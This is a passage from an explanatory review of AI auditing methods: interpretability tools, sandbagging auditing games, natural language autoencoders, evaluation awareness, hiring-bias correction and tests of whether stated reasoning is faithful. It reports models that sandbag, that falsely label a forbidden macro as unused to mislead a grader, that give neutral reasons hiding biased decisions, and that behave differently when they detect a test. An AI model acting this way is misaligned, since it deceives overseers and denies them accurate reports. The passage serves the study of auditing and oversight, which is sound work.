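The answer is "yes". A model with truthful training adds that oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. A model with false training gives the same answer but cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score. The second model's three statements are all correct, so someone who sees only this case has no reason to doubt them.

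A second query would expose the false reason if it changed the user to an authorised one with a trust score of 90 and a simple request, and changed nothing else. None of the stated conditions would then hold, but the model would still answer "yes", because the three facts in its real rule would not have changed. Gradient attribution should also flag the false reason, without a second query, by scoring "Low", "Off" and "90" above "Unauthorised".

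The auditors in the experiment couldn't choose their queries. Each saw ten random inputs with the model's answers, usually with one tool's output for the same ten. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that seemed to fit, and GPT-4.1 used it to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information besides the ten answers | No training in giving reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
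|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing, which maps influences between components | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Reading the model's reasons worked better than any white-box tool when the reasons were true, but auditors did better ignoring them when they were false. The two gradient methods added roughly three to five points where the model gave false reasons or had not been trained to give any. The other white-box tools did not reliably help. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

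Those gains understate what the gradient methods found. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the auditors identified the facts in the rule, penalising both missed facts and wrong ones. For models not trained to give reasons, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The auditors often knew which facts mattered but misjudged thresholds such as the 70 for risk. A rejected applicant would benefit from learning that the hiring model uses career breaks, even if nobody could establish the exact cut-off.

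The researchers also used the car-buying models to examine why the tools differed. With relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in the scores. With the logit lens, it explained about 2%, while which fact it was explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed what was in the model's input, while the gradient methods showed what the model was using.

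But a program with no access to the models' internals did about as well. It generated many decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their predictions by vote. On models that gave false reasons, it scored 78.5%, against 78.7% for relevance patching. The method assumes that the model's rule is a decision tree, which was true here, but a reviewer of a real hiring model couldn't count on that.

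The tools also matter less when a reviewer can make many queries. With only three example answers, relevance patching led by about ten points on the models without true reasons, but the gap narrowed with more examples. A reviewer who can send the hiring model thousands of altered résumés therefore needs relevance patching less.

### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the improvement that any white-box tool can bring:

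$$\text{gain}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

D is the auditor's record of queries and answers, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's output. Y is the model's answer to a new input X. The gain from the tool is the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y given D, V, X and W, minus the accuracy of the best possible predictor given only D, V and X. The gain is never negative, because a predictor need not use W.

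The term I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and a yes/no question with even odds contains ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of uncertainty. If the tool supplies 0.02 nats, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.02}=\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$$

The gain is then at most ten percentage points. If the best predictor without the tool is right 75% of the time, the best one with it is right at most 85% of the time. Although 0.02 nats is under 3% of the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers, it allows a useful gain but doesn't guarantee one. An auditor who misreads the tool's output may gain nothing.

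In the proof, p is the probability of "yes" before the auditor sees the tool's output, and q is the probability afterwards. The best predictor always picks the more likely answer, so its chance of being right goes from ½ + |p − ½| to ½ + |q − ½|. The average gain is at most the average size of the change from p to q. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that change in terms of the information gained, and averaging over all cases gives the formula.

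If the model's explanation and earlier answers already show what it will do, the tool adds nothing. The hiring model's weights are therefore most useful for predicting its recommendations when its explanations are poor. A reviewer usually has to run some tests to find out whether the explanations are poor.

### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so an agent was never wrong to suspect a model of having one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, which means underperforming on a test to conceal an ability, and included models that did not sandbag. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A second team of three or four people had to identify which ones sandbagged. For comparison, it had a small model that it knew did not sandbag.

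The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three models that were not sandbagging, and concluded that the only model fit for deployment was one of the two that were. The scoring rules probably encouraged them to overstate their confidence, but they still classified only one of the five models correctly.

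The auditors cleared one sandbagger even though the probes gave it high deception scores across many tests, more consistently than any other model. They didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and had some reason not to, because harmless habits such as overusing double negatives also raised the scores, and the probes failed on the second sandbagger.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on one correct answer to a test and checked whether its score on the rest jumped. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to try the method on the one test where the other sandbagging model underperformed. Later analysis found that the training would have raised that model's score by 35 points. A model that wasn't sandbagging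 also improved by ten points on one test, so a higher score after training doesn't prove sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The sandbagging models had some suspicious components, including ones related to errors and refusals. But in an ordinary Llama 3 model, the strongest component during the tests was about refusing an unethical request, which an auditor could have mistaken for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers still disagreed about whether the tool would have helped.

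False alarms become more serious when few models are at fault. If five of 100 hiring models had a hidden bias, an audit that caught 60% of the biased models and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest would flag three biased models and 19 unbiased ones. The real rates are unknown and can't be estimated from a game with one team and five models.

Auditors have done better with models that don't hide what they are doing. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a person working with an AI agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and did not flag two benign ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel.

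### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The main objection to these games is that a real bias in a hiring model is more likely to come from the model's training text or from past hiring decisions than from an employer planting it. Such a bias could be harder or easier to find than a planted one.

There is good evidence that some planted behaviours are too easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow topic. The differences revealed the topic even on just the first few tokens of random, unrelated web text. A model trained on risky financial advice produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". An agent with these clues was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than agents that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated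 text into the training mostly removed the traces.

Szablewski and colleagues found that a tool's success can depend heavily on how the experimenters trained the model. They gave models of about a billion parameters harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a military topic came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they found that mixing unrelated data into the training did not reliably make a quirk harder to detect.

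The best results in that study generally came from comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. A reviewer of the hiring model should therefore also ask for the version from before the maker's final training. However, the comparison may not reveal the bias if the earlier version already had it.

Planting a behaviour can also make some tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models by a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Some of its earlier failures may therefore have come from damage to the test models, though the evidence is only a correlation. This possibility weakens an argument Zhong and colleagues make for Pando, that tools that fail on simple rules with clearly labelled facts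 are unlikely to succeed on real models.

Wang and colleagues also planted biases closer to those that worry job applicants. Their medical models favoured certain answers based on a patient's sex, age or race, such as a low dose for Asian patients. Across 163 models, an auditing agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Three white-box tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty made the results for age worse. Without white-box tools, the agent tended to do better when a model mentioned the bias more often in its own reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A hiring model that penalises women without mentioning their sex would probably be harder to catch by reading and questioning alone.

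The most direct reply to the objection is to test the tools on behaviours nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses from ordinary models and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, a Gemma model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. It made the mistake only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the old names had misled it.

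The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model under study, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but that didn't help either. A weak auditor therefore can't fully explain the tools' poor results.

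Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier for the tools to find because they often show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually a detail of the prompt. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the detail and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

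For the nurse's résumé, such a tool might report "career break" and "rejection", which the reviewer already knew. Deleting the career break and running the model again would show whether the break had affected the result. A full investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost Karvonen and colleagues about one or two dollars.

The study didn't test gradient attribution, the method that helped in Pando, and it excluded steering because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment itself. It covered only behaviours that a simple prompt edit can explain. Reviewers need white-box tools most when no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for the harder ones.

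## Reading activations to explain real recommendations

Language models can treat job applicants unequally even if nobody has trained them to. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had commercial and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) screen 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They varied the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman and asked whether to offer an interview. In every prompt, they warned the model not to discriminate.

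With short prompts, interview rates hardly differed between the groups. The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, the gap between Black and White applicants grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Averaged over four versions of the warning, the gaps reached 12 points. Black applicants consistently had higher interview rates than White applicants, and women had higher rates than men, even after the researchers cut phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture.

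The gaps also depended on parts of the prompt that an auditor might not think to vary. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. They returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, though that test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An auditor who tried only one of these prompts could have found a large bias or none.

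Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet gave different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning contained neutral grounds for the decisions and no mention of race or gender.

### Correcting the bias from inside

Karvonen and Marks found the bias by varying the input, which takes only black-box access. They used the models' internals to correct it.

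The correction relies on earlier findings that models often represent a concept such as gender as a direction among their activations. Activations from texts about women tend to lie further along it than activations from texts about men. Karvonen and Marks computed the direction in each layer from short invented scenarios that had nothing to do with the résumés. They ran the model on one set of scenarios for each group and averaged the activations over each set, which gave r₊ and r₋. The direction u comes from the difference between the two averages:

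$$\tilde d=\frac{r_+-r_-}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde d}{\|\tilde d\|}$$

σ contains the standard deviation of each number in the activation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by σ stops a few numbers that vary widely from dominating the result. The second formula scales the direction to a length of one.

For any activation v, the inner product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far it lies along the direction. The neutral point b is halfway between the two group averages, and the correction moves every activation to it:

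$$b=\tfrac12\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big),\qquad v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

Suppose the averages are 5 for women and 1 for men, so b is 3. An activation at 4.6 from a woman's résumé moves down by 1.6, and one at 1.2 from a man's résumé moves up by 1.8. Both end at 3, so this direction no longer distinguishes them. The parts of the activations at right angles to this direction don't change.

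Karvonen and Marks made this change for race and gender at every token and in every layer while four open-weight models screened the résumés. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The models' MMLU scores dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and in settings without bias the average acceptance rate moved by at most 1.8 points. A cruder version, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

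The correction also provided evidence about why the models favoured some applicants. In a separate test, Karvonen and Marks removed the demographic clues from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges also differ in prestige, so the gap alone did not prove that the models were responding to race. But correcting the activations with the direction for race, which came from the unrelated scenarios, greatly reduced this gap too. A reviewer who could only swap colleges on a résumé would have found it harder to tell whether the models were responding to race or prestige.

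A reviewer could test a single rejected applicant the same way, by neutralising the gender direction and running the model again. If the recommendation changed, the reviewer would also need to try random directions, because almost any disturbance might reverse a borderline decision. With a closed model, the reviewer would need the maker's cooperation. The study used prompts without job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two genders, so its figures don't apply directly to an employer's system.

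### Testing a path through the model

Changing a résumé can show that a career break affects the recommendation without showing what the model inferred from the break. The model may treat the nurse's break as a sign that her skills are outdated or that she is a mother. Deleting the break would reverse the rejection in both cases, but an employer would find the first reason much easier to defend.

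Attribution graphs are one way to find such intermediate steps. A graph shows which of a model's internal components were active on one prompt and estimates how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known example from Anthropic, in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. According to the graph, a component for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

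At that point the path was only a hypothesis, since the model might have linked Dallas to Austin directly, without using Texas. The researchers therefore suppressed the Texas component and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Texas had played no part, the swap should not have changed the answer. In the nurse's case, a reviewer would suppress a component for motherhood and see whether the model now recommended an interview.

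Each graph takes a great deal of human work and explains only one prompt. An employer with ten thousand applicants could produce them for a few disputed cases at most. The components also belong to a substitute model, which researchers train to imitate the original while keeping its parts visible. Two networks can give the same outputs but work differently inside, as Méloux and colleagues found with their tiny circuits, so a graph may describe the substitute correctly and the original wrongly. In the Dallas test, the components came from the substitute, but the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld point out that the test reduces this problem without removing it.

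### Turning activations into English

A natural language autoencoder saves much of this work by describing activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build both halves of the pair from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, which writes the description, receives the activation in the place where a word would normally go. The reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the original. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original h and the reconstruction:

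$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h-\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\big\|^2$$

The verbaliser (AV) and reconstructor (AR) are usually scored together by the fraction of variance explained, which compares their reconstruction error with the error from guessing the average activation every time. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the pair's error is 0.35, the score is 0.65. Anthropic's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

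The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the true activation as its target. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training favours those that let the reconstructor get closest to the original. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs ended in garbled text while their scores went up.

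Anthropic has used the method to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations had mentioned Russian before the point where "vodka", the obvious cue, appeared in the question. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

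In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. In a task that prohibited macros, Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a label saying it had not. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that researchers found similar signs of unspoken reasoning about a grader while training Claude Opus 4.8.

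Researchers can also use descriptions to intervene on a model. Opus 4.6 normally completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbits in the description to mice, and the carrots to cheese. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half of the attempts, the second line then ended with a rhyme that fitted the edit, such as "mouse". The plan for the rhyme therefore had some influence on the line, though the method was unreliable.

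Anthropic also repeated the auditing game using AI auditors, who looked for the model's hidden motive of pleasing an automated grader. Auditors with an autoencoder found it in only 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the training data. Auditors with other tools found it less than 3% of the time.

### Good reconstruction and true explanation

False details, such as the invented white jacket, are common in these descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. A reviewer can catch these errors by reading the text, but claims about what the model is doing with the text are much harder to check.

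Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective does not test such claims. Suppose the verbaliser describes the activation at the nurse's career break as "a gap in employment, which makes the model doubt the applicant's commitment". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second half offers an explanation, and deleting it may not change the score. Replacing it with "which makes the model think the applicant is a mother" may not change the score much either. Whether or not the new wording is true, it lowers the score only if it moves the reconstruction further from the original activation. In the Dallas experiment, by contrast, a false account of the Texas component would have predicted the wrong answer.

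Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on a related subject also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld think that closeness to the subject improves the reconstruction, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closer. They also note that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas it should have fallen if the score penalised falsehood.

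Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter in a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. Dingeto replaced one specific claim in a description with a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions as a whole reconstructed the activations well, but replacing a claim made the reconstruction worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on how large a decline in reconstruction quality counted).

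Some of the other 98% of claims may be true, because a true claim can make no difference to the score. The 2% is also a lower bound, since in a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Probes gave firmer evidence for the same pattern. They recovered the gist of a text about three times as accurately as its specific facts. A description such as "nursing résumé with a gap" may therefore be fairly reliable, but a detail such as "the gap lasted fourteen months" needs checking.

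Dingeto also found a worse problem in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser used some false words as a private code that the reconstructor trained with it had learned to interpret. A separately trained reconstructor could not use the code, so a reviewer could detect one by asking for scores from an independent reconstructor. In another experiment, an adversary edited descriptions to contain lies but still score well, avoiding about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused. A maker under investigation could in principle do the same, so a high score is weak evidence when the maker supplies the descriptions.

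*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested an autoencoder whose first stage of training consisted almost entirely of false descriptions. It scored 0.68, close to the 0.70 of an ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The score may have stayed high because the descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that quote may carry most of the information the reconstructor needs. The result may not hold for larger systems, because the experiment used a small model and little data, and even the ordinary autoencoder made plausible claims much less often than Anthropic's.

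Bazzani and Mossing addressed some of these problems in November 2026 with an improved autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It takes in activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions in the text. In a short final stage of training, another AI rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

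Bazzani and Mossing also tested the method on tasks closer to an audit. Qwen could infer an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the descriptions revealed knowledge that ordinary questions missed. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more from the text alone, so descriptions of its activations would have less to add. None of the improvements helped in another test, which was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which is what a rejected applicant most wants to know.

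Anthropic's researchers treat descriptions as a source of hypotheses. They look for themes that recur across many tokens, since repeated claims are more often true, and try to confirm them with other methods before fully trusting them. This is sound practice for a case like the Russian replies, where they could inspect the training data. Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is hardest to get for hidden aims and beliefs, which auditors most want the tool to find. They also worry that a regulator who has read about a method for revealing a model's "thoughts" might treat a description that shows no problem as proof that there is none.

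### Predicting what would change the answer

A reviewer who can rerun the model may find it easier to check a hypothesis than to produce it from activations. In the August 2026 study of natural behaviours, access to activations did not help an AI predict the effects of editing a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues already knew those effects because they had run the edited prompts. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15.

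The predictor's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour above one that did not, where guessing gives 0.5. In a sweep of settings on a Gemma model, access to activations changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The predictor did use the descriptions it read. Sometimes a description revealed a memorised association and improved the prediction, but about as often it missed the point or misled the predictor.

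Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the autoencoder contributed to Anthropic's own case studies. They described four of the behaviours to two Claude models that had finished training before the paper appeared, and asked for likely causes. For every behaviour, each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. These causes included the faulty translations behind the replies in Russian. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the result suggests that a reviewer could often get a good list of hypotheses without white-box access.

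After training on thousands of these experiments, models got better at predicting whether an edit would change their answers. But another model trained on the same data predicted this equally well, so there was no sign that a model could use private knowledge of its own workings.

A reviewer can test the nurse's case directly by running the résumé 30 times with the career break and 30 times without it. If the model recommends an interview in 6 runs with the break and 24 without, removing the break raises the rate from 20% to 80%. The standard error of that difference is about 10 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The reviewer needs the prompt, the settings and permission to send queries, but not the weights.

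Reading activations instead would be slow if the reviewer covered every token. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that released verbalisers produce about 130 tokens of description for each activation. A 2,000-token résumé would therefore produce 260,000 tokens, about as much text as two or three novels. Reviewers may not need to read it all. On three of four datasets about concealment and hidden instructions, reading the descriptions at 5% of positions preserved nearly all of the chance of finding one that described the threat. Reading 5% for the résumé would mean about 13,000 tokens, but the study did not test whether this works for finding bias.

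Torrielli and colleagues also found that existing verbalisers can work on modified copies of a model. They applied the verbalisers, without further training, to copies that had learned to conceal a secret word, and 14% to 27% of the descriptions named the word. This would help a reviewer examine an open-weight model that an employer had adapted for hiring. The reviewer could look for something the model had learned to conceal, even without knowing which facts on the résumé to change.

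A rerun tests only the changes that someone thought to make, and an edit can alter more than intended. For example, removing a career break also makes the applicant's experience look more continuous. Removing the break also can't show whether the model inferred outdated skills or motherhood from it. Telling these apart requires further edits, such as adding a recent training course. Those edits still take far less work than an attribution graph, so a reviewer should usually try them first.

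### Models that recognise a test

Reruns are least useful when the model may be behaving well because it has detected a test, since every rerun is another test. For example, auditors often test for discrimination using pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. A hiring model that detected these artificial applications could treat them equally and still discriminate against real applicants.

A reviewer with access to a model's chain of thought can sometimes see evaluation awareness there. When the model doesn't mention it, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had an AI grader read descriptions of their activations. They counted a response as aware if even one description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7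 of those 10 the model never mentioned it.

According to Anthropic, the rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In real conversations on Claude.ai it was below 1%. Because a match with any of 50 descriptions is enough to flag a response, small grading errors add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, it would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The rate in real conversations is well below that, so such errors probably don't explain the 16% and 26%, unless the grader makes more of them on test material.

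To check the measure further, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards a representation of being tested, which raised the rate, and away from it, which lowered the rate. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. This never raised the rate, although several of the differences were within the margin of error. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model distinguishes tests from real use, but doubt that it has to be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial wording or of exam formats would respond to the same changes.

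The measure can also miss awareness. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Opus 4.6 mentioned suspecting a test more often than the descriptions showed that suspicion. The randomly chosen tokens usually fell outside the few sentences that mentioned it, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no awareness. The percentages are therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model believes it is being tested.

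Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) makes the strongest practical case for giving outsiders this kind of access. Apollo, which tests models for deception before release, argues that evaluators must now assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects their results. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. If those rates cover the same cases, a reviewer who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of the awareness. Apollo also cites the 16% from the autoencoder but doesn't say that it comes from a single test.

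A model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. Working with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic found that suppressing internal representations of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also increased some kinds of misbehaviour.

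The o3 experiment required permission to rewrite the model's reasoning but not to read its activations. It can't reveal the effect of awareness that never appears in the reasoning. Suppressing the model's internal representation of that awareness can reveal its effect, provided that the steering doesn't cause the misbehaviour itself. Steering towards honesty, for example, made the AuditBench models confess to faults they didn't have. A careful reviewer would also steer in random directions with the same strength and compare the results.

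Apollo Research asks for the raw chain of thought, activations, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with fewer safeguards. If a developer suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo Research would benefit from this access, but the evidence supports its request. Developers have already found that these methods change their results, and outsiders can't repeat the checks without them.

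More recent results make the problem look larger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

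The 96% is not comparable with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, because the models, tests and measures all differ. A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea or behave no differently. If almost every response includes the thought, a reviewer learns very little from detecting it. The reviewer would learn more by suppressing the thought and seeing what changes, which requires write access to the activations as well as read access.

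With the employer's help, a reviewer can test the hiring model more easily by sending altered copies of real applications through the ordinary system, mixed in with genuine ones, and comparing the recommendations with those from an announced audit. If the recommendations match, recognising the audit probably made little difference. Evaluators can't do this with blackmail or sabotage, because a realistic trial could harm someone. They have to rely on simulations for those behaviours, and access to the model's internals is much harder to replace.

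## Tests of whether stated reasoning reports the real causes

A reviewer needs no special tools to understand and dispute a claim in a model's stated reasoning, such as the hiring model's claim that a nurse has too little experience. But the reviewer rarely knows the real cause of the rejection, and so can't check the reasoning against it. Claude 4 Sonnet gave neutral reasons for decisions that changed with an applicant's apparent race or gender, and Karvonen and Marks could tell only because they had changed the names themselves.

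In most tests of stated reasoning, the experimenters put a cause into the prompt, so they know what a complete account would have to include.

### The hint experiment

The experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then repeat the question with a hint, such as a sentence saying that a professor believes the answer is C, when C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenters check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They leave out all other cases because, if the hint changed nothing, the model has no effect to report.

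Suppose, with invented numbers, that they ask 1,000 questions. Adding the hint changes 300 answers, 240 of them to the hinted option and 60 to one of the others. The reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of the 240 cases, so the acknowledgement rate is

$$\frac{\text{switched to the hinted option and mentioned the hint}}{\text{switched to the hinted option}}=\frac{60}{240}=25\%$$

In the remaining 180 cases, a reader would find an argument for C and no mention of the professor. Some of these answers may have moved to C by chance. If each question has four options, and 60 answers moved to the two that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, then perhaps 30 would have moved to C without the hint. Excluding those 30 raises the share of switches whose reasoning mentions the professor to 60/210, or about 29%.

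A reviewer could run the same experiment on the hiring model by adding a line to the prompt saying that the model rejected this applicant last year. Some employers' software may already supply such a line without anyone thinking of it as a hint.

The method goes back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased models with suggested answers and with examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models followed these cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and tested six kinds of hint. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

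In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, using hints modelled on Chen's. Five of the six hints added text to the prompt and together moved 10,276 answers to the hinted option, about 34% of the answers they could have changed. The sixth hint only reordered the options and changed very few answers. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged each hint. For comparison, a second method searched the reasoning for keywords and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

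| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
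| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The overall rate of 69.7% is much higher than Chen's figures, but the two are hard to compare. Young's hints were more explicit, and the one about the stolen answer key told the model to use it. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in Chen's and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the wording of the hints, a possible update to the model and a more generous judge all contributed to the difference. The overall rate also depends on the mix of hints. The last two kinds supplied 59% of the cases, and weighting all five kinds equally would lower the rate to 63%.

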